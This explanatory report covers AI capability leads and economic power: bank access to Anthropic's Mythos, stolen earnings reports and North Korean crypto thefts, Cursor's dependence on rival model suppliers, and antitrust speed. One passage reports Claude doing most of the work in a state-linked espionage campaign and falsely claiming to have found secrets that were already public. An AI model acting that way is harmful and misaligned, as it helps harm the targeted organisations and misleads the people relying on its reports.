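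Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). British banks still had no access six weeks after the model first caused concern. The governor of the Bank of England said that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis but that politics appeared to be holding this up, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says* (2026). If he was right, Anthropic did not fully control who could use its model even before the June order.

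The authorities that supervise American banks also had to wait for access. Semafor reported in April that the Treasury was still seeking its own access while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. CNBC reported that the Federal Reserve still lacked access in mid-July. According to the banking news site Bankygate, the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that the central bank did not control who could use the model. He argued that financial institutions should be able to protect themselves with advanced AI. A supervisor without Mythos would find it hard to check what a bank said the model had found.

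Little is public about smaller banks' access to Mythos. Federal regulators declined to tell a congressional committee which banks had the model, or how many, according to Punchbowl News' *Regulators dodge Qs on megabanks, Mythos*. Many small banks rent their main systems from outside software companies, so they can benefit indirectly if their supplier has access. Since August, banks on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have also been able to scan their own code with Mythos through Claude Security, four and a half months after JPMorganChase and the other launch partners began using the model.

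### The case for restriction and the evidence so far

The argument for restricting access was strongest in April, when attackers had nothing comparable. Giving Mythos to every bank at once would have required checking thousands of applicants quickly, and one careless or dishonest applicant could have let criminals use it. Anthropic also chose partners whose software protects many people. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

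According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from open-weight models instead of applying for access. This objection becomes stronger as open-weight models improve. Once anyone can download a model with the abilities that Mythos Preview had in April, withholding those abilities will protect few people, though withholding those of Mythos 5.2 may still give defenders some useful months. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, but in June about 200 organisations had them.

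The partners clearly found a great many flaws, and users such as Mozilla have made their products safer, but it is much less clear that the partners gained on their competitors. Anthropic's figures cover flaws found, not break-ins avoided or customers won. Many of the partners were already large companies with good security teams, so they would probably have suffered fewer successful attacks than competitors even without Mythos. A fair test would compare the partners with similar companies that applied at the same time and had to wait, but the names of most applicants are not public.

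## Hacking for profit: stolen earnings reports and stolen cryptocurrency

Hackers with much weaker tools than Claude Mythos have made about $200 million by trading on stolen company news, and investigators blame North Korea for stealing more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency. These thefts show how much money hackers can make and what limits their profits.

### Trading on tomorrow's results

Companies listed on US stock exchanges report their results every three months to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Many use a filing agent, a firm that helps prepare and submit the reports. They upload a draft to the agent's system hours or days before publication. From early 2018 to September 2020, a group of Russians stole these drafts from two agents. They bought a company's shares if its results were better than investors expected, bet against the shares if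 the results were worse, and closed their positions soon after publication.

The group made close to $100 million from these trades on an investment of roughly $9 million, according to *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. It lost nearly $10 million on its other trades, so it showed no obvious skill at trading without the stolen reports. Prosecutors put the net profit at about $93 million. The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) gives a figure of at least $82.5 million, and Judge Saris's *Memorandum and Order* (2023) notes that the total was in dispute.

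The group's choice of companies revealed the scheme. Of the more than 2,000 earnings announcements it traded on, over 97 per cent came from clients of the two agents. A witness at the trial put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion. For comparison, if the agents had handled half of all announcements, the odds of randomly picking their clients 40 times in a row would also have been less than one in a trillion. The SEC also found that when one agent secured its systems in January 2020, the group largely stopped trading in that agent's clients and concentrated on the other's. The hackers still went unnoticed for about a year at one agent and two years at the other.

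American police could not reach Vladislav Klyushin, whose Moscow technology company was at the centre of the scheme, until he went skiing in Switzerland in March 2021. Swiss authorities arrested and extradited him, and a US court sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $34 million. He had served less than three and a half years when the US president commuted his sentence in July 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange, according to the SEC (2025), though he still owes the money. The other four defendants were still at large when the court sentenced him.

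A profit of $93 million over that period is about $35 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of Medallion's average annual profit. Medallion was right only slightly more than half the time, while Klyushin's group had the next day's news. But the group could use that news for only a few hours each quarter, and larger trades would have moved prices further and attracted more attention.

### How much of the news reached prices early

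An earlier group stole press releases between 2010 and 2015 from three newswires, the companies that distribute them. The SEC (2015) charged 32 people and alleged more than $100 million in profits. A former hedge fund manager who traded on the releases got five years in prison and had to forfeit $14.4 million, according to *Former Hedge Fund Manager Sentenced to 60 Months’ Imprisonment* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2019).

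In *Price revelation from insider trading*, Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022) used these thefts to measure how quickly private information enters prices. The hackers gained and lost access to each newswire at different times, so the economists could compare earnings announcements the hackers could see early with ones they could not. They found that the hackers' trading caused 15 per cent more of the news to reach prices before publication. For example, if good results would normally raise a share's price by $10 overnight, early buying would raise it by $1.50 before publication, leaving an overnight rise of $8.50.

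That average includes many announcements on which the thieves may not have traded. For the announcements in the SEC's cases, the figure was as high as 50 per cent, according to Akey, Grégoire and Martineau's lecture slides, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026). Kyle's model predicts the same proportion for a single informed trader, although here more than 100 people had bought the stolen news. Market makers also responded by charging more to trade the affected shares. In an earlier draft, Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2019) found evidence that professional traders without the stolen news had traded in the same direction. The thieves' own trading therefore reduced their advantage within hours.

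Investigators made progress after police in Mexico arrested one of the hackers. The SEC also developed software to flag suspicious trades made before announcements. The traders had used many accounts, but the owners were often relatives or friends.

### North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

A thief can profit from stolen cryptocurrency without trading on it. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI quickly blamed North Korea. Fortune (2025) puts the theft at $1.4 billion, roughly 40 per cent of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year.

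The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up 51 per cent from the year before, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea likely stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency last year* (2026). That implies about $1.3 billion for 2024. In *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), TRM Labs, another analysis firm, attributed $643 million in thefts to North Korea for the first half of 2026, down from about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025.

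Then, in the autumn, hackers stole $6.36 billion from Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. This raised TRM's total for 2026 to $7.4 billion and its total since 2017 to $12.8 billion, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026). Without Binance, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, half the 2025 total. The FBI blamed North Korea for this theft too, which North Korea denies. The running totals are also uncertain, since TRM's figures imply $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, while Chainalysis counted at least $6.75 billion, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea stole $2.57b of crypto in 2025, report says*.

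Binance and other companies froze about $2.8 billion of what the thieves took, which left $3.6 billion, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so investigators can follow the coins without knowing who holds them. TRM Labs runs a network of more than 70 members who share thieves' wallet addresses, and claims that this cuts the response time from days to minutes. TRM has an interest in promoting the network, but the sum frozen after the Binance theft suggests that tracing works at least sometimes.

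To spend what remains, North Korea has to exchange it for ordinary money, which it does through helpers in countries such as China, Russia and Cambodia. The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say* quotes a researcher as saying that the hackers pass what they steal to Chinese money-laundering gangs. Nobody has published reliable figures for what these gangs charge. If they kept 20 per cent of the $3.6 billion, North Korea would receive about $2.9 billion, or 45 per cent of what the hackers took from Binance.

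### Why prosecution deters a company more than a state

A company that stole $6 billion would be easier to punish than North Korea. Police could search its offices, courts could freeze its bank accounts and its managers could go to prison. North Korea's hackers work for their own government, which is unlikely to hand them over. The country is already under heavy sanctions, so other governments have little trade left to cut off. The money also matters more to a poor country. The amount stolen from Binance equalled nearly 20 per cent of North Korea's annual output, and hacking may pay for almost half of its banned weapons programmes.

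Other governments also disagree about enforcing the sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored them, and 11 countries have since set up their own monitoring team. A state that leads in AI would have much more to lose than North Korea. If the United States or China robbed foreign banks, its own banks and exporters would be easy targets for retaliation.

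### Stolen trade secrets

A thief can use stolen trade secrets without laundering them or placing a suspicious trade. The owner still has the original files, so it may never notice the theft. But the thief has to turn the secret into something it can sell. A company that steals the design of a better battery still needs a factory, and if it sells the battery openly, the victim can buy one, take it apart and sue.

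Stealing technical secrets usually helps a follower more than the leader, because the leader has less to learn from its rivals. Such theft therefore tends to shorten leads. A leader may gain more from stealing its rivals' business plans. For example, a builder might plan to bid $95 million for a contract to be fairly sure of winning it. If it learns that its only competitor has bid $100 million, it can bid $99.9 million instead and earn an extra $4.9 million at the customer's expense.

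In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. At that rate, if staff time were the only limit, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations as they could without AI.

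The group succeeded against only a small number of its targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found secret information that was already public. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate what the stolen information was worth, so outsiders cannot tell whether the campaign was profitable. Anthropic discovered the campaign because the spies were using its service, and it closed their accounts. It would not have had that chance if the spies had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

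### How the thefts compare with spending on AI

SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Spending $200 billion a year works out to about $550 million a day.

| Thefts | Amount | Time Alphabet takes to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Klyushin's group, 2018 to 2020 | $93 million | 4 hours |
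| Newswire thefts, 2010 to 2015 | over $100 million | over 4 hours |
| North Korea, 2025 | $2.02 billion | 4 days |
| North Korea, 2026 | $7.4 billion | 2 weeks |
| North Korea, since 2017 | $12.8 billion | 3 weeks |

These amounts don't subtract any funds that were frozen or the cost of laundering. North Korea's thefts are small by Alphabet's standards, but $7.4 billion would cover about 15 training runs at the estimated cost of Grok 4. A government with that much money would still have to find enough chips, and sellers willing to break export controls.

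### What better AI could change

AI could let hackers attack more targets at once, but that would not necessarily earn them more money. TRM Labs counted 207 cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, while the total stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. The median theft was worth about $219,000, so matching the Binance theft would take around 29,000 thefts of that size. A lead in AI would be worth far more if it let a thief rob a few of the largest exchanges than if it only allowed more small thefts.

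It is not clear how much AI has helped with such thefts so far. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM, told The Straits Times that North Korea's best hackers seem to be using AI a great deal, but he also called deceiving employees "their bread and butter". North Korea has no known frontier model of its own, so the largest thefts on record probably did not depend on a lead in AI.

AI could also read stolen files faster. The newswire hackers had access to thousands of press releases, each valuable for only a few hours. Akey and colleagues know of 724 announcements that the hackers traded on, mostly by larger companies whose figures and wording gave the same signal. An AI system could read every release and find profitable trades in less obvious cases.

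According to the SEC's figures, Klyushin's group made at most $165,000 per announcement. If AI had let the group trade on five times as many announcements, it might have made up to $410 million, which Alphabet spends in 18 hours. The gain would probably have been smaller, because the group had an incentive to choose the most profitable announcements first.

### Whether a better attacker would be caught

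All these figures come from thefts that somebody noticed. A much more capable attacker might leave no evidence, and there may already be successful thieves whom nobody has identified. In the newswire case, the authorities believe the $100 million they found was only a fraction of what the thieves made.

A more careful group could have hidden the pattern that exposed Klyushin. If the two agents handled half of all announcements, the group could have reduced their clients' share of its trades from 97 to 50 per cent by adding about 1,900 trades in other companies. These trades would have earned nothing on average and cost little. But nearly all the group's profits would still have come from the agents' clients, and a regulator could check that too. To hide it, the group would have had to lose money on purpose or make fewer trades with the stolen news.

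Profits from trading on stolen information would be easiest to hide inside a large trading firm. An extra $100 million would be only 0.25% of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue. But the firm would be risking a very profitable legal business, and a former employee could expose it. It could also hide only a limited amount. To earn as much as Alphabet spends on capital projects, it would need five times Jane Street's 2025 revenue every year, which regulators would investigate.

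Anonymity is less useful to a cryptocurrency thief, because exchanges can block stolen coins without knowing who took them. Binance also suspended withdrawals on several networks after the theft. If thefts on that scale became common, exchanges could delay every large withdrawal, which would inconvenience honest customers but give investigators more time.

A better attacker would have the greatest advantage in stealing trade secrets and business plans. It could read a competitor's bids for years without making a suspicious trade or moving any stolen money, and the competitor might blame its losses on bad luck.

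## Cursor and Google: suppliers that become rivals, and the speed of competition law

A company that supplies something essential to a competitor can harm that competitor without hacking it. Many firms that sell AI products are vulnerable to this because they rent their models from developers that sell similar products. One example is the maker of Cursor, a program that software engineers use to write code with the help of AI.

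### How Cursor came to depend on its competitors

Cursor launched in March 2023, and by the end of April 2026 its annualised sales were $3 billion. It relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Information reports that Cursor's gross margin was minus 23 per cent in the quarter that ended in January, partly because computing was expensive. This means Cursor spent $123 on providing its service for every $100 its customers paid.

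Both suppliers also sold their own coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Fortune (2026) lists similar products from Microsoft and Google. *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* (鲍) reports that Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor that Claude Code was more a research project than a major commercial venture. By February 2026 Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor. Anthropic had also depended on Cursor, whose purchases, according to one employee, once made up 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

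Cursor responded by building its own model, Composer, on top of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That alternative may not last, because Cursor has told two US congressional committees that it will consider phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Cursor also sold itself for $60 billion in shares to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had merged with his AI developer xAI in February. Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it the computing power to build stronger and cheaper models.

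### OpenAI's notice and its reversal

SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

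IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) predicted that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex. Either motive would have led OpenAI to do the same thing, so outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart. However, OpenAI let programmers keep using its models in Cursor through their own accounts, which a company determined to shut Cursor out would probably not have allowed.

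Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had an interest in reassuring customers, but if the figure is right, Cursor could have survived losing those models.

OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended the deadline on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and the agreement puts tighter limits on how SpaceX can use the models' output. The companies did not disclose the financial terms (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

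OpenAI also did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may want more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope that OpenAI will rent its data centres, as Anthropic does for a reported $1.25 billion a month. If that figure is right, Anthropic now depends on SpaceX, a competitor, for computing power, while SpaceX's coding tool depends on Anthropic's models.

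Anthropic had treated another coding tool, Windsurf, more harshly. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice, whereas OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

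OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and license its technology, and the startup Cognition bought the rest of the company. Anthropic restored access once OpenAI no longer seemed likely to own Windsurf. In both cases the supplier objected more to the new owner than to the tool, and access continued or returned within months. But by then Windsurf had lost its independence, and it is unclear how much losing access contributed to that.

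### How a supplier can squeeze its customer

A supplier can partially foreclose a rival, without cutting it off, by raising the price of an input, delaying delivery or providing a worse version. One form of partial foreclosure is the margin squeeze, in which the supplier charges more for the input but keeps the price of its own finished product the same.

Suppose a developer sells a coding tool for $20 a month and also sells model access to a rival whose tool costs the same. The developer then raises the price of access from $12 to $16 per customer.

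| Rival's monthly figures per customer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of its tool | $20 | $20 |
| Model access | $12 | $16 |
| Other costs | $5 | $5 |
| Profit | $3 | −$1 |

The rival cannot raise its own price to $24 without losing customers to the developer's $20 tool. If running the model costs the developer $6 per customer and its other costs are also $5, the developer still makes $9 on each of its own customers. The rival therefore loses money even if it is just as efficient as the developer.

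European courts treat such a squeeze by a dominant company as an abuse in its own right. They ask whether the company could make a profit on its own product if it paid the price it charges its rivals, and here it would lose $1. American law is more lenient. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected such claims where the supplier had no duty to sell to its rival and did not set its retail price below cost.

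An ordinary price change can have a similar effect. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 mini for shutdown on 11 December 2026 and recommended GPT-6.1 Terra as its replacement. At the prices listed in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the monthly bill for a tool that uses 8 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens per customer would rise from $4 to $13 per customer. The increase is not evidence of a squeeze, because Terra is a better model and the prices are the same for everyone. The tool's owner could switch to GPT-6 Luna for $1.30. But a small firm that charges $20 a month has to redesign its product or change its prices whenever its supplier updates the range.

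### When a developer earns more by selling

In the margin example, the developer originally earned $6 a month on each of the rival's customers ($12 for access minus $6 to run the model). If it refuses to supply the rival at all, it loses that $6 but gains $9 from every customer who moves to its own tool. Refusing therefore pays only if more than two thirds of the rival's customers move. For a rival with 100 customers, the choice might look like this:

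| Developer's decision | Customers who move to its tool | Monthly profit from this group |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access | 0 | $600 |
| Refuse, with no other good supplier | 80 | $720 |
| Refuse, with a second supplier nearly as good | 10 | $90 |

If a rival has a second supplier, a developer that refuses to sell to it loses those sales, while the rival can keep most of its customers by changing models. Each developer therefore has a reason to sell, even if it would prefer that neither did. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic probably protected Cursor better than its contracts did.

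At these invented margins, cutting Cursor off looks unprofitable for OpenAI. If 5 of every 100 Cursor customers used OpenAI's models, OpenAI would lose $30 a month and need four of the five to move to Codex to break even. But most of them could more easily switch to Claude within Cursor.

A developer is more tempted to refuse to sell to a rival when its lead is large, because customers are then more likely to switch products to keep using its model. It may also fear that the buyer will use the model's answers to train a competitor. If four months of sales to SpaceX helped xAI catch up a year sooner, OpenAI could lose far more than it earned from the sales. The December agreement addresses this by limiting how the output can be used, but the effect of those limits depends on whether OpenAI can detect violations.

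Refusing to supply a customer also has a disadvantage that the table leaves out. Truell wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". A customer that has seen one supplier threaten to withdraw will try to have two, which reduces each supplier's power over it.

### Why winning with a better product is lawful

The main US law on monopolies, section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, does not make it illegal to be a monopoly. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a company violates section 2 if it has monopoly power in a market and gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than merely through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

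Suppose one company's AI writes software at half the cost of anyone else's, and 90 per cent of customers choose it. The company breaks no law by winning them. It can also charge a high monopoly price, which the Supreme Court described in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) as part of what attracts innovators. But if the company pays every computer maker to install only its tool, rivals may be unable to reach customers even with a better product. A court would then ask whether the contracts harmed competition, and whether any benefits justified the harm.

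Even a monopolist can usually refuse to sell to a rival. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. The Court later placed the case at or near the outer limit of the law. Cursor would have had difficulty using it against OpenAI, because OpenAI supplied a twentieth of Cursor's traffic and competed with several other developers.

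A company could therefore gain great economic power from its capability lead alone without giving a US court any reason to intervene. There is a good argument for this rule. If companies risked punishment for winning, they would have less reason to improve their products, and customers would lose the savings. But the rule also protects a monopoly created by a temporary lead for as long as the company avoids excluding anyone.

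### Six years of *United States v. Google*

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 for monopolising internet search. Google handled about 90 per cent of US searches, and in 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to Apple, Samsung and others to be the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. He accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but found that the payments had kept rivals from getting enough users and data to compete.

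His September 2025 remedies ban exclusive contracts and require Google to share some search data and results with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Google can still pay for default positions as long as the deals are not exclusive.

| Stage | Date | Time since the lawsuit began |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling that Google broke the law | August 2024 | 3 years 10 months |
| Remedies | September 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
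| Oral arguments on appeal | January 2027 | 6 years 3 months |

Both sides have appealed. They asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the appeals court chose January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The losing side could then go to the Supreme Court.

Google's main defence is the superior-product rule. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Google also says the default contracts never stopped phone makers from promoting other search engines, according to Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*. If Google wins, its duty to share its data will also end.

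The government and the states consider the remedies too weak and want the court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states warn that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. This is a reinvestment loop in which profits go into default contracts instead of chips.

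The first ruling in the Google case took 198 weeks. AI models have stayed on top for a median of seven weeks, so 28 such leads could have followed one another in that time. Even GPT-4's lead of 352 days would have ended almost three years before a ruling. The Google case is not unusually slow. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 and has not yet gone to trial. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* describes a European case about restrictions that Google allegedly imposed on websites from 2006 to 2016. The European Commission fined Google in 2019, a court annulled the fine in 2024, and in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended reopening the case.

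Competition law is least able to deal with leads that last perhaps one to three years. A company could use that time to sign long contracts or buy its distributors, and by the time a court ruled, the lead would be gone but the acquisitions would remain. Courts do not need to deal with a lead that disappears in seven weeks. Google's position in search lasted long enough for the court to act even though the case was slow, and the delay let Mehta extend his remedies to generative AI, which barely existed as a business when the case began.

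### Acting before the damage is done

Merger control works faster because it applies before a deal closes. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the authorities and normally wait 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more information. SpaceX announced its purchase of Cursor in June and completed it about two months later.

Merger control cannot stop a company from growing without acquisitions, and blocking a deal can protect the market leaders. SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, so blocking the purchase might have left those two with less competition. Companies can also avoid a conventional merger, as Google did when it hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed Windsurf's technology.

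The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets rules in advance for large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The Commission presumes that a company is one if it meets two size tests:

- It has at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in Europe, or a market value of at least €75 billion.
- One of its platform services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

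Gatekeepers may not use the private data of businesses on their platform to compete with them, and may not rank their own products unfairly above others. The Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover without proving that a practice harmed competition.

The EU's Digital Markets Act covers listed services such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. The original list does not include AI models, and the tests for gatekeeper status are based on the number of users, not capability. A developer that kept its best model for its own use would therefore not become a gatekeeper because of that model. Companies object that the rules delay new products. Apple blamed the Act when it held back several AI features in the EU in 2024, though it may have had other reasons to blame it.

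Some authorities can order a company to stop a practice while they investigate. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about two months after Meta announced them. Such orders are almost as fast as the Indian regulator's ban on Jane Street. But an authority that acts before it has all the evidence may stop something lawful and useful, and it can act only against practices it already knows about.

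### Access on equal terms

A government could require leading developers to sell their models to everyone, including competitors, at the same price. Cursor would then not have had to worry about who owned it. But a rule that only bans discrimination would let a developer refuse to sell to anyone. To cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, the law would have to force the company to start selling it.

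Forced sharing could discourage investment. Suppose a model costs $480 million to train, the estimate for Grok 4, and has a four-month lead. If the developer earns $200 million a month from exclusive use, it earns $800 million over those four months and recovers the training cost. If immediate access for competitors cuts that to $100 million a month, it earns only $400 million and loses money by building the model. A regulator could let the developer charge more for access, but if the price is too high, forced sharing achieves nothing. The regulator would also have to reconsider the price every time a better model appeared.

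Security is a more serious objection for some models. A competitor with guaranteed access could train its own model on the model's answers, and a dishonest customer could use the model for attacks. In June the US government restricted who could use Mythos 5, which is the opposite of requiring equal access. A duty to share could exempt dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason to describe more of their models' abilities as dangerous.

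The remedies in the Google case show how much supervision even a limited duty to share with rivals needs. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a technical committee told the court that Google could share search results with AI companies and still prevent them from using the results to ground a chatbot's answers. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government is demanding more than Mehta's order requires. More than a year after the order, Google and the government are still arguing over what Google has to share.

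### Taxes and the windfall clause

A government can tax a leader's profit without proving that the leader did anything wrong. But a normal profit tax does little to slow the reinvestment loop, because since 2025 US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. If a developer earns $10 billion and pays it all to shareholders, it owes $2.1 billion at the federal rate of 21 per cent. If it spends the $10 billion on chips instead, it may owe nothing that year. Removing the deduction would slow the loop, but would also discourage investment that makes the whole economy richer, and some companies would build their data centres abroad.

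*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extreme profits they might make. A company might agree because the promise earns goodwill immediately and costs almost nothing unless the company becomes extremely rich. In the paper's example, a company would give away none of its annual profits below 0.1 per cent of world GDP, 1 per cent of those between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

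With world GDP at $110 trillion, the clause's lowest profit threshold is $110 billion. A company with $200 billion in profit would give away $0.9 billion, and one with $2.2 trillion would give away about $230 billion. The clause would have almost no effect on any company that exists today, and a company could dominate several industries long before it had to share much. The clause also redistributes money without changing who controls the AI.

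The company might also abandon its promise once keeping it became expensive. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 per cent in the new company but lost its claim to everything above the cap. A contract with an independent charity would be harder to change, because the charity could refuse a new deal and sue for the money.

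## Could one company outgrow the world economy?

A company that produced more than everyone else put together would be far more powerful than Google, Amazon or Jane Street. In an August 2025 essay, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considered how this might happen. The essay is mainly about countries and ends with a shorter version of the argument for a single company. He calls it speculative and holds its conclusions lightly. He assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can automate mental and physical work.

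### Why a lead in output might grow

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. The US economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and that ratio will hold if both keep doubling at that rate.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate after AGI. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more AI systems and robots. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. He illustrates the effect with this formula:

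output = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years since the start, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. If *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the gap widens like this:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
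|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it must stop applying before then. Davidson's argument depends only on growth becoming very fast. In another of his examples, the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both follow the same growth path, the follower stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 2⁷ = 128 times as large.

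### Trade and dependence on other countries

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone, but countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75 per cent traded with one another, they would act as one larger economy and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

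He thinks a lead in AI might raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of the total. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with only 8 per cent.

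The United States could also form a bloc with its allies. By Davidson's figures, the US, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent of world output, so the bloc would lose its majority if any member left.

Leading countries also depend on products they cannot make. American chip designers need factories that use machines from the Dutch company ASML, and working out how to build those machines would take years. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output but would need 1.6 doublings to recover, which would take 19 months if output doubled every year and 37 years at 3 per cent growth. Ending trade therefore looks like a small sacrifice only if growth is already extremely fast.

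Isolation also must not cut the leader's output by a larger share than everyone else's. If the leader produces 60 per cent of world output, and isolation cuts its output by two-thirds and everyone else's by half, the two sides end up producing the same amount. Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid some of this damage by reducing trade gradually, or by using the threat of stopping trade to negotiate better terms.

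### Copying and the risk of setting a precedent

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is diffusion, the spread of technology from one economy to another. During the twentieth century, countries such as China and Japan at times grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technology that others had invented. In year 40 of the example, the larger economy grows by 10 per cent a year and the smaller by 1.7 per cent. If copying raised the smaller economy's growth to 10 per cent, the larger economy would stay six times its size. If the smaller economy grew any faster, it would start to catch up.

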